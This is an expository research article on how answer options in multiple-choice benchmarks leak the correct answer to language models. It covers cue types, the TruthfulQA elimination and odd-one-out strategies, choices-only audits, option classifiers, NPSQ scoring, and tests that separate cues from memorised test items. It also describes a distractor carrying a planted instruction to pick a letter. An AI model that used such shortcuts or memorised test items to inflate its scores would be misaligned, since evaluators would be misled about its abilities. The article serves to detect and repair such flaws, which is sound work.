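# Answer Options as Shortcuts in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks: Detecting Them, and What Shuffling and Deletion Fix

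## How wrong answer options can give the right one away

A multiple-choice benchmark is a set of exam-style questions used to score language models. Each item has a stem, which is the question text, and a short list of options. One option is the key, the answer that counts as correct, and the others are distractors, wrong answers meant to seem plausible. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly designed in Kansas in 1914. The format's main appeal, then and now, is that it is easy to grade. Someone who guesses uniformly among k options gets 1/k of the items right on average, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. This is called the chance level, and a multiple-choice score is hard to interpret without it.

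A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer among the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) notes that the model therefore only has to separate the right answer from some wrong ones, not generate it. It can use any difference between them to do this. If right answers tend to be longer than wrong options, for example, a model can beat chance by picking the longest option without using the question at all. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without the ability the question was written to test.

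The general phenomenon is called shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved. It had learned to use location, and nothing in the training data indicated that it should use shape instead. New test pictures from the same source could not reveal the problem, because the shortcut worked on them too.

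### From story endings to answer options

An early warning came from the Story Cloze task, in which a system reads four sentences of a story and picks which of two endings fits. The designers had the same crowd worker write both endings for each story, so that differences between authors could not give the answer away, and nine baseline programs scored roughly at chance. Then Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a linear classifier on the endings alone, using their length and their sequences of words and characters. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system of the day. The same workers wrote differently when asked for a wrong ending, using slightly shorter sentences, fewer pronouns and more words like "hates".

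A year later two groups found the same weakness in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second one, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The answer should depend on both sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset. It labeled about 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to add a negation for contradiction and a purpose ("to catch a stick") for neutral. For entailment, they tended to drop words or replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of this probably goes back to the instructions, whose sample entailment mentioned "animals"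 and "outdoors". Both words were among the strongest signs of entailment in the data.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses to fit a label. Writing to fit a label can't be the only cause, though, because the gain was 21 points on one dataset that a program had assembled from older annotations. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't help either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses reached 88% accuracy on hypotheses written by GPT-4, against 72% on SNLI's own.

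Multiple-choice items can contain the same wording cues as inference items. But they show several options rather than a single hypothesis, so the relations between the options can also give the right answer away.

### Six kinds of cue

Cues in the wording of options all arise because keys and distractors come from different populations of text. Suppose a reader sees one option at a time, half of them keys, and has to tell which are keys. If key texts follow a distribution P and distractor texts a distribution Q, no rule can sort them with an expected accuracy above ½(1 + TV(P, Q)), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. When P and Q are identical, the reader's expected accuracy is 50%. Nobody can compute this distance for real exam questions, and Chandak and colleagues point out that any single classifier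 gives only a lower bound on how separable the options are. So a failed attempt to find a cue is weak evidence that there is none, as the nine Story Cloze baselines showed.

Exam boards know most of these cues well. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) treats them as flaws that reward the "testwise" student. The example items below are invented.

The most familiar cue is a key that is longer or more hedged than its rivals.

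> What does salt do to the freezing point of water? (a) Raises it. (b) Usually lowers it, by an amount that depends on how much dissolves. (c) Leaves it unchanged. (d) Doubles it.

According to the NBME guide, writers tend to compose the key first and give it the most care, and those who teach often add caveats and explanations, which can make it longer and more detailed than the wrong options. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, found this flaw in 20.6% of the multiple-choice items from a year of exams at a veterinary school. Students seem to benefit from it only modestly. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, the average score was 66% on items with the flaw and 62% on items without it.

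Then there is the odd one out.

> What did the town ban from its main square in 1987? (a) Bicycles. (b) Scooters. (c) Skateboards. (d) Fireworks.

Three of these options are things to ride and (d) is not, so (d) is probably the answer. This pattern appears when a question writer bases all three distractors on the same wrong idea.

A writer who starts from the key instead, and changes one piece of it at a time, produces the reverse.

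> Where and when did the two kings sign the treaty? (a) Vienna, 1825. (b) Geneva, 1815. (c) Vienna, 1815. (d) Vienna, 1805.

Vienna appears three times and 1815 twice, and only (c) has both. The NBME guide calls this clue convergence. A test-taker who uses it picks the option most like the others, which is the opposite of the odd-one-out rule. Which trick works depends on the habits of the people who wrote the benchmark's questions, and a classifier can learn those habits by training on part of the benchmark.

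Keys and distractors may also come from different authors or sources.

> How does a vacuum flask keep tea hot? (a) The flask keeps tea hot because its lid produces warmth. (b) Vacuum between walls, little conduction. (c) The flask keeps tea hot because the steel stores sunlight. (d) The flask keeps tea hot because tea cools slowly in the dark.

Wrong answers written by a language model can differ in style from correct answers written by people. In a single item this looks like another odd one out, but the difference recurs across the dataset, so it can give the answer away even when there is only one distractor. MedHallu, a medical benchmark, pairs the conclusion of a research abstract with a false answer from a language model. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six countable features of each answer, including its length, hedges and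 negations. On MedHallu they report an AUC of 0.82, meaning that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AUC was 0.97 on HaluEval QA, whose false answers are also model-written, mainly because those answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Correct answers can therefore stand out by being shorter as well as by being longer. HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, also combines human-written correct answers with machine-written wrong ones.

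Some distractors fall without any comparison, because they are absurd or simply false in themselves.

> Why did the 9.15 train leave late? (a) A signal failed. (b) The rails had melted into the river. (c) Trains cannot run on Tuesdays. (d) The driver was two hundred years old.

If a reader can reject r of k options as wrong, a random guess among the rest is correct with probability 1/(k − r). Rush and colleagues found implausible distractors in 22.9% of the items they examined. They attribute these to writers who run out of good wrong answers before reaching the required number and add weak ones to fill the gap.

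The last cue has nothing to do with wording.

> What is the capital of Australia? (a) Sydney. (b) Melbourne. (c) Canberra. (d) Perth.

If the key were (c) in 40 of every 100 items in this quiz, answering (c) every time would score 40%. Real exams have had milder imbalances. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* documents that too many keys were in positions 3 and 4 in Spain's 2009 exam, an imbalance that was gone a year later. The veterinary exams had their keys spread almost evenly, so the problem isn't inevitable.

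The NBME guide also lists cues that depend on the stem. An option might not fit the grammar of the sentence it completes, or the key might repeat a word from the stem. An audit that hides the stem will miss these shortcuts.

### Options that mean something on their own

How much an item's options can reveal about the answer depends heavily on whether they are complete statements. An example comes from UA-JudgeExam, the bank of 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine uses to examine candidates for its appellate courts. Ovcharov (2026) turned it into a benchmark in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* and gives a typical item, which asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". The Ukrainian words for "minor" and "various" look similar, but the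 civil code uses only "minor". Another distractor refers to property rights where the code refers to personal non-property rights. Neither distractor is absurd to a layperson, but someone who knows the code could rule out both without seeing the question, because they don't sound like real law.

Other items list three statements in the stem and offer the options "i and ii", "i and iii", "ii and iii" and "iii only". Without the stem, "i and iii" is neither true nor false and is no more hedged than the other options, and it can be the right answer in one item and a wrong one in the next. LEXam, a benchmark drawn from 340 law exams, has four-choice items that all work this way, with no option longer than 33 characters. When Ovcharov ran the same options-only test on it, the result was at chance level. Since both benchmarks test law, Ovcharov concludes that the format of the options, not the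 subject, determines whether the problem can arise. Two benchmarks are a small sample for that conclusion, but the reasoning about options that only refer to statements in the stem hardly depends on sample size.

That reasoning applies only to the content of the options. When options point to numbered statements, the correct answer can still appear too often in one position, and a writer can still include statement i in three of the four options, which recreates the convergence cue. Rush and colleagues also cite studies in which these combination items had poor reliability and did poorly at distinguishing strong students from weak ones, so rewriting a whole question bank in this style would be a poor way to repair it.

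### A cue, a habit and a memory

When a model scores above chance without seeing the question, it may have found a cue in the options, but there are at least two other explanations. People often confuse the three.

Position bias is a model's preference for a particular slot or letter, regardless of what the option there says. If the benchmark's correct answers are unevenly spread across positions, this bias can raise the model's score without any understanding of the questions. In UA-JudgeExam, the correct answer is A in 28.9% of items and D in only 21.5%, so a model that always answers A without reading anything will score 28.9%, where chance is 25%.

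The other way options can give the answer away is through memory. If the items were in the training data (contamination), the model may recognise the set of options and recall which one was right. This doesn't depend on flaws in the writing, so a perfectly balanced item is as vulnerable as a clumsy one.

Changing a test item affects textual cues, position bias and memorization differently. When the options are shuffled, a textual cue moves with its option, while a position bias stays with the slot. A memorized answer moves with the option if the model has retained the answer's text, but stays with the slot if it has retained only the letter. In a new item written in the same style, the cue should still work, but the model has no memorized answer to use.

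### The TruthfulQA case

The best-documented example of answer options giving away the correct one is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The questions were meant to be answered in free text, so each came with several true and several false reference answers to help with grading, many of them paraphrases of each other. The multiple-choice version, MC1, reused one true answer and typically four or five false ones per question. In the original code, the model assigned a likelihood to each answer separately, and the most likely answer counted as its choice. Later users began showing the model all the options at once, which made it possible to recognize the paraphrases by comparing options.

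Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja measured how much this shortcut helps by applying two rules to a sample of 256 questions. Turner published the work in a post as TurnTrout (2025), *Gaming TruthfulQA*.

The first rule is that any option that implies another must be wrong, since only one option can be correct. One item asks about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" and offers four options: smoking weed, smoking marijuana, drug use in general, and the loss of innocence in children. The weed and marijuana options imply each other, and both imply drug use, so a test-taker can rule out those two without knowing the song. The second rule is to pick the odd one out, which here is the loss of innocence, the correct answer.

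The decision tree applies both rules to an item, sees which leaves fewer candidates, and guesses at random among those.

| Strategy on the 256 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Eliminate by implication where possible, otherwise guess | 57.1% |
| Always pick the odd one out | 73% |
| Decision tree, from hand labels | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, with a model applying the rules | 66.6% |

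GPT-4, which did see the questions, scored about 60% at its release. At least one of the rules worked on all but 37 of the 256 questions. The 79.6% is somewhat uncertain because it assumes that someone applies the rules exactly as in Turner's labels. A logical error behind the implication labels, which Turner credits Alex Cloud with pointing out, may also have inflated it a little. The 66.6% is more reliable because Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which options implied others and which stood out, without seeing the question.

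In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's creators, cuts each item to two options: one true answer and one false answer, chosen by hand to express the misconception and to match the true one in format and length where possible. With only one false answer, a model can't pick the odd one out or eliminate options that paraphrase each other. The paper also argues that past scores were likely valid, because nearly all models did better on the two-option version than on the old one. A model that drew useful hints from the extra options should have done worse without them.

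This argument is weakened by the rise in chance accuracy, from 22.4% in the old format to 50% with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest blindly. It scores 80% with two options and about 69% in the old format (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.224). It would still score higher with two options unless the shortcut raised the accuracy of its guesses in the old format above 50%, more than double the chance level. The comparison is therefore evidence against heavy use of the shortcut, but little evidence about moderate use.

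The new version's options also give answers away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone and reached 83%, and Namjoo and colleagues reached 68.9% using only their six surface features. Negation is the main cue. They report on the project page for *Judging by the Cover* that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This comes from the subject matter more than from careless writing. The questions are about things that many people wrongly believe, so the truthful reply is often "no". Balancing the cue would require questions where the popular mistake is to deny something true.

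## Measuring how much a model scores without seeing the question

Turner and Kurzeja started from cues they already suspected, such as the odd one out. A more general way to test for shortcuts, without suspecting a particular cue, is to show a model the options without the stem and measure how often it picks the key. This is the model's choices-only accuracy. If it is clearly above chance, the model can get some of the items right without the question.

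UA-JudgeExam is a useful example because it is a large question bank written to test people, not models. Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published it in July 2024 with every answer marked, as five PDF documents totaling 1,672 pages. It covers general legal knowledge and administrative, commercial, criminal and civil law. Ovcharov extracted the items with a table parser, then again with a program that shared no code with the first. The two extractions agreed on the marked answer in 98.4% of items. This check matters for an options-only test because extraction errors that affect keys more often than distractors would themselves be a cue to the answer. The first parser lost the spaces between words in 489 items, but it damaged keys and distractors about equally often (0.91% of keys and 0.84% of distractors).

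### Rules that need no model

An audit should start with rules that anyone can run in a spreadsheet. They take almost no effort, and when one of them scores well, the auditor already knows why.

| Strategy on the 11,990 items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Shortest option | 25.3% |
| Longest option | 27.8% |
| Always A | 28.9% |
| Option with the most words | 30.1% |
| Search for the options in Ukrainian law | 12.8% |
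| Claude Haiku 4.5, options only | 38.3% |

Length is a weak cue in this bank, since the average key is only 2.6 characters longer than the average distractor. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, scores much higher than any of the length or position rules, so it must be using something else.

The search rule tests the suspicion that exam writers copy the right answer from a statute and invent the wrong ones. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the first twelve words of each option and found them for 58.0% of correct options and 43.8% of wrong ones. The rule picks an option only when the other three are not found in the legislation. This happens in 19.6% of items, and the pick is right in 65.1% of those, so the rule correctly answers 12.8% of the whole bank.

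That is far below chance because every item on which the rule makes no choice counts as wrong. Someone who used the search where it singled out one option and guessed at random everywhere else would score 0.128 + 0.804 × 0.25, or about 33%. That would be the best of the simple rules, so the table doesn't support Ovcharov's conclusion that the leak has nothing to do with quotation. A small pilot tests this conclusion more directly. Haiku scored 43.3% on items whose key quotes a statute and 34.7% on the rest, while a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did slightly worse on the items with quoted keys than on the others. But Haiku's two figures are based on only 97 and 75 items, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −6 to +23 points, and quotation may well explain part of the leak.

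### Asking a model

The prompt has to make clear that the question is missing on purpose. Ovcharov tells the model that it will see four answers to a hidden legal question, and asks for the letter of the one most likely to be correct. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, also told their models to use "any strategy necessary", mainly to stop them from declining to answer. When they switched to a standard exam prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 48.4% to 41.3% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and GPT-5 Mini fell from 52.9% to 49.4%. A preliminary look at the replies suggested that most of the drop came from models declining to answer. Offering "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered GPT-5 Mini's score by about as much. All of these scores are still far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

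Other changes of wording matter less. Ovcharov tried five phrasings with three models on 400 items, and each model's best and worst scores differed by 3.3 to 6.1 points. The one model that scored at chance did so under all five phrasings. One sensible prompt is therefore enough to find a large leak, but a difference of a few points between two studies may come only from their prompts.

Each item should go to the model several times, with the options in a different random order each time. The correct answer is then equally likely to be in any position, so with four options, position bias alone yields 25% on average. An auditor who can run only the printed order has to correct for the bias afterwards. Ovcharov used eight random orders per item for Haiku.

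The method used to extract answer letters from a model's replies can reverse the result. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested six video benchmarks with the video hidden and the question and options visible. On one of them, QBench-Video, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 17.3% under the benchmark's own scorer, where chance was 37.3%, which would suggest that the model could not answer without the video. Under a more tolerant parser, the same replies scored 50.8%. The official scorer accepts only a bare letter, and in 562 of 868 replies the model had put its letter in parentheses.

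Ovcharov's parser looks first for an explicit phrase such as "Answer: B", then for a letter at the start of the reply, and then for the last letter that stands alone. Some replies still yield no letter. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave no letter on 13.1% of calls with a limit of 2,048 tokens and on 1.9% with twice that limit. Pixtral Large had 71 missing answers in one run, but 67 of them were server errors that the software had saved as empty replies. An auditor can fix such cases by raising the token limit or repeating the call.

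The auditor has to decide how to score real refusals. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the items and gets 40% of the others right. It scores 40% if the auditor leaves the refusals out, as Ovcharov does, and 32% if they count as wrong. If each refusal gets 25% credit, the average for a random guess among four options, the model scores 37%. This last rule keeps the score comparable with chance, because a model that refuses everything gets 25%. The auditor should report the share of refusals alongside the score under any of these rules.

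It also helps to save the full replies. Ovcharov didn't save them in the main runs, and had to rerun two models to check whether a gap in the parser had affected their results, which it hadn't. The rerun went through a different provider, and the models changed their letter on 5% to 7% of items, but neither model's total moved by more than 0.2 points. The total is much more trustworthy than the result on any single item.

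### Where the leak is

Haiku's 38.3% is an average over eight tries per item. Ovcharov also counted how many of the eight tries were right on each item. If a model guesses afresh every time, each try succeeds with probability 1/4, and the number of hits X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = h) = C(8, h) × (1/4)^h × (3/4)^(8 − h)

Here C(8, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the eight tries succeed. For eight hits the formula reduces to (1/4)^8, or 1 in 65,536. In a bank of 11,990 items, a guesser should therefore get all eight tries right on 11,990 / 65,536 ≈ 0.2 items. Haiku got all eight right on 1,419 items, or 11.8% of the bank. A guesser should miss all eight times on about 1,200 items, since (3/4)^8 is about 0.10. Haiku missed all eight times on 3,517.

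The eight tries weren't fully independent. Ovcharov drew each order at random from the 24 possible orders of four options, with repeats allowed, so the average item got 6.9 different orders. Counting seven tries instead of eight raises the expected number from 0.2 to 0.7, which doesn't change the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that a model that reads the options shouldn't be compared with one that guesses afresh in each order. It may pick the same option in every order for reasons unrelated to the right answer. If it did so on every item, it would be right eight times out of eight on a quarter of the bank, or about 3,000 items, and its average would still be 25%. So the 1,419 items prove that Haiku's choices are stable, but they don't by themselves prove that the options leak the answer. Haiku's average of 38.3% does prove it, because picking the same option every time can't by itself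 raise the average above 25%.

The counts still show that part of the leak is in the items Haiku always gets right. Haiku never picked the key on 3,517 items, so it picked the same distractor all eight times on at most that many. If its fixed preferences were unrelated to the answer, it would pick the key all eight times about as often as it did each of the three distractors, which is on at most 3,517 / 3 ≈ 1,172 items, but it did so on 1,419. Ovcharov took this concentration as a reason to try deleting the leaking items.

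### How many items to test

Eight orders of 11,990 items come to almost 96,000 calls, so it is tempting to test a sample. For an accuracy p measured on n items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 items and an accuracy near 25%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 4.2 points. A leak as large as Haiku's would be obvious, but a small one could easily be missed. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 27.4% on the 8,128 items left after Ovcharov filtered the bank, with an interval of 26.4% to 28.4%, which excludes chance. The same score on 400 items would have an interval of 23.0% to 31.8%, and an auditor would probably report it as "at chance". If a model's true choices-only accuracy were 28%, a sample of 400 would fail to distinguish it from chance more than two-thirds of the time.

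This happened in Ovcharov's own study, where nine models appeared to score at chance on a first sample of 400 items. On the full set, one of them, DeepSeek R1, scored 1.5 points above what its preference for certain letters would earn. Testing all the models on the same 400 items had also given them a shared error. Their scores shifted together by an average of 1.0 point on the full set, which could not have been predicted from any single model's interval.

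Measuring an accuracy near 25% to within one point takes about 7,200 items. Testing each item in more option orders can't replace adding items, because it only measures the same items more precisely. Many benchmarks are smaller than that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, random guessing can score anywhere from 19% to 31%. A sample also has to be random or balanced by topic, because taking the first items in a file can overrepresent one topic. For example, 74% of the first 2,000 items in the UA-JudgeExam file are administrative law.

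### Results on other exams

Scores like Haiku's are common. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested twelve models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU (college-level questions in 57 subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). All twelve beat chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning before answering raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, so an auditor on a budget can start without it.

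Models also beat chance on medical benchmarks without seeing the question, even though many exam questions describe a patient at length and the options are closely related diagnoses or treatments. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) hid the questions in three benchmarks: MedQA (from the US licensing exam), MedMCQA (from Indian entrance exams) and the medical parts of MMLU. All had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B typically scored 40% to 50%, and the first two passed 50% on the MMLU questions.

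In *ReMedQA*, which is mainly about reliability, Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote each item in several ways, such as removing the letters or asking for the three wrong options, and checked whether a model answered every version correctly. With the question hidden, the share of items answered correctly in every version fell below 10% on every benchmark. They conclude that the options-only scores come from fragile statistical shortcuts. But one variant replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options", which removes the text that could have given the answer away, so even a model using a stable cue should fail there. When the variants only removed the letters or replaced them with Roman numerals, average accuracy stayed well above chance. The low reliability figure is therefore weak evidence that the cues are fragile.

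These scores don't show how the models found the right answers without the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, runs the choices-only test with a majority vote of three strong models. It then checks whether the models inferred the missing question, which is less worrying than relying on a shallow cue.

### Training a classifier on the options

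Training a model to use cues in the options is a stronger test than prompting, because a prompted model has to find the cues without training. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on a random half of the test items and measured accuracy on the other half.

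Comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options requires a common scale. If a model solves a share s of the items and guesses the rest, as in the TruthfulQA calculation, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)c, where c is chance accuracy. The last column gives s, calculated as (a − c)/(1 − c).

| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier, options only | Share solved, if the rest are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
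| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The raw accuracies for the two are almost equal, but the leak in MMLU-Pro is nearly twice as large. MMMU-Pro asks about pictures, and the classifier saw neither the picture nor the question. By the same formula, Haiku's 38.3% on UA-JudgeExam corresponds to a leak of 18%.

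Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on the options of MMLU-Pro. This is lower than the 41% with training because prompting measures what a model can get from the options with the knowledge and expectations it already has. Training measures how well anything in the wording separates keys from distractors in that particular benchmark, including writers' habits that no outsider could know. If the writers happen to make their keys shorter than the distractors, for example, a classifier will learn this from a few hundred examples, while a prompted model may expect keys to be longer and do worse than chance.

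A benchmark author who wants to check whether the options give away the answers should train a classifier on the options alone. Someone who wants to know how much of a published score may come from the options should prompt the model that earned it, without the question. As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, neither test proves that a model uses the options this way when it can also read the question. The classifier's result is more relevant to published scores if the model was trained on similar items, because the model may then have learned the same patterns.

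If the same set of options appears in several items, a random split can put copies in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score by remembering them. A low test score is also informative only if the classifier has learned its training data. Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, which did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU but no better than a constant answer on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. DeBERTa couldn't even fit the training examples with ten options. An auditor who had tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that MMLU-Pro's options contained no shortcuts.

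### Scoring what the question adds

A different approach leaves the benchmark as it is and changes how a model's answers count. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, score each option by how much more likely the question makes it. Let P(x | Q, C) be the probability that the model gives to option x when it sees the question Q and the list of choices C, and P(x | C) the probability when the question is blank. Their score, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), is

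NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

The numerator is the change in an option's probability caused by the question. The denominator is the largest increase possible, since a probability can't rise above 1. An option scores 0 if the question doesn't change its probability and 1 if the question raises its probability to 1. The option with the highest NPSQ counts as the model's answer.

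Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50% without the question and 60% with it, while option B goes from 10% to 30%. Ordinary scoring picks A, but NPSQ picks B, scoring it 0.48 against 0.26 for A, because adding the question raised B's probability more.

Cho and colleagues also use the two probabilities to count how often the options dominate a decision. They take the model's two highest-ranked options and split the gap between their log-probabilities into the part that was there without the question and the part that the question added. If the first part is larger, they call the decision choice-sensitive. In the example, A's lead over B comes entirely from the options, and the question narrowed it. On HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, roughly 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the models saw all the options together. Such decisions are often right. When Llama 3.1 8B answered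 MMLU questions by letter, 24% of its decisions were choice-sensitive, and 60% of those were correct.

To test the new score, NPSQ, Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each item with something irrelevant. In one format, the model never sees the options together, and the scorer compares how probable each option is as a continuation. In this format, Llama chose "Hello, everyone." on 93% of HellaSwag items under ordinary scoring and almost never under NPSQ. NPSQ's advantage was smaller in the usual format, where the model answers with a letter. On MMLU, the model chose a planted option containing an instruction to pick a particular letter 27% of the time under ordinary scoring and 10% under NPSQ.

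NPSQ can also penalize a model that knows the answer. Suppose a model gives the key a probability of 90% from the options alone and 88% once it sees the question, while a distractor rises from 2% to 6%. The model still strongly favors the key, but NPSQ gives the distractor 0.28 and the key −0.21, so the answer counts as wrong. This will tend to happen on the items whose keys are easiest to guess from the options. A low NPSQ accuracy can therefore mean either that the model doesn't understand the questions or that it could already pick the answers from the options alone. NPSQ also needs the model's probability for every option, so it can't score a model whose provider returns only text.

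## Telling a shallow cue from memory and from legitimate inference

How to repair a benchmark depends on how a model reached a high choices-only score. If the model uses a cue in the wording, the options need rewriting. If it has memorized the items from its training data, better-balanced options won't restore the test, and the benchmark needs new items. If it infers the missing question from the options and then answers it, it is using much of the knowledge the item was meant to test, and the item may not need repair.

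### Early tests for memory and guessing

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to separate these explanations with prompts alone. They showed four open models, including LLaMA-2 70B, a few solved examples and then only the options of an item from ARC, MMLU or HellaSwag. The models beat the majority baseline (the score for always giving the most common answer) in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline.

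Their test for memory reversed the choices-only setup by keeping the question and removing everything useful from the options. One prompt printed the correct answer in all four slots, another left the slots blank, and a third had no options. A model can name the right letter in this test only if it has memorized it. The scores beat the majority baseline only once, and only slightly.

The prompts can rule out only a memory that links a question to a letter, and by the paper's own account they would miss a model trained on the same items in a different option order. A model might also remember the text of the right answer rather than its letter. That memory would be useless when all four slots hold the same text, but it could work very well on a list of options without a question.

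Next they tested whether models compare the options with each other. They showed each option on its own and asked whether it was true or false. A model scored 1/m if it called m options true, including the correct one, 0 if it called only distractors true, and 1/4 if it called nothing true. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they were using relations between options, such as one option differing from the rest. On HellaSwag, two of the three models compared did better with one option at a time. This is consistent with a cue in the style of the machine-written endings, which is noticeable in a single ending.

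The scoring lowers results on the one-at-a-time test, though, because a true-or-false answer doesn't record degrees of confidence. A model that rates the key slightly more plausible than the distractors, but labels all four options true, scores 25%, even though it would pick the key if it had to choose one. Some of the gap on ARC and MMLU may come from this.

Finally, they asked each model to guess the missing question and then answer its guess. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as the plain choices-only prompt. Replacing the guess with a random question from the benchmark lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were making some use of their guesses. For LLaMA-2 on ARC, the researchers read the guesses behind 43 correct answers. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the real one, and none copied its wording. In the other 58%, the model reached the correct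 option by answering a different question.

### Swapping distractors and training on test items

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, concluded much more firmly that high choices-only accuracy comes mainly from contamination. They tested 17 open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and two collections of Chinese exam questions, CMMLU and CEVAL. Most models scored well above chance from the options alone. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag this way, compared with 89.2% on the complete items. In subjects like algebra and logic, where the options are often just numbers or true/false, every model was close to chance.

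They then shuffled the options to rule out other explanations. The average on ARC only fell from 38.37% to 38.19%, so neither position bias nor memorized answer letters can be the main cause.

The second change kept each key but replaced its three distractors with wrong options from other items in the same subject. Cao and colleagues wanted to test whether something about the key itself leads models to choose it, in which case they should still choose it over the new distractors. Qwen2-72B's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on CEVAL. Most models stayed above chance, but the drops were large enough that Cao and colleagues suspected the models had memorized the original sets of options.

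All three explanations predict this drop, however. New distractors break up a set of options that a model remembers, but they also destroy an odd-one-out pattern and remove the information from which a model could guess the question. For example, a model can guess from four treaties that the question is about a treaty, but it can infer little from one treaty listed with a date, a king and a crop. The swap does measure how well a model can identify the key without its original distractors. Qwen2-72B was 23.8 points above chance on MMLU before the swap and 10.3 points above it afterwards, so it kept a little over 40% of its advantage. That remaining advantage could come from either the style of the key or a memory of its text.

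The strongest evidence for contamination comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues trained models on test items. The models' choices-only accuracy was near chance beforehand and rose with the number of items they were trained on, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 on three benchmarks. To check that the models weren't just learning a general trick, the researchers also took 30 subjects from MMLU and 30 from CMMLU, trained on half of each, and tested the models on both halves.

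| Model and benchmark | Subjects | Options only, before | Options only, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 15 in training | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 15 untouched | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU | 15 in training | 33.3% | 62.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU | 15 untouched | 32.0% | 34.4% |

This shows that contamination is enough to produce very high choices-only accuracy, but it doesn't show that it did so in the 17 released models. Nobody outside the companies knows how often these items appeared in the training data, and a few passes over test items alone is far more concentrated exposure than a stray copy in a huge collection of web text. The correlations have the same limitation, because they relate accuracy to an amount of exposure that the experimenters chose.

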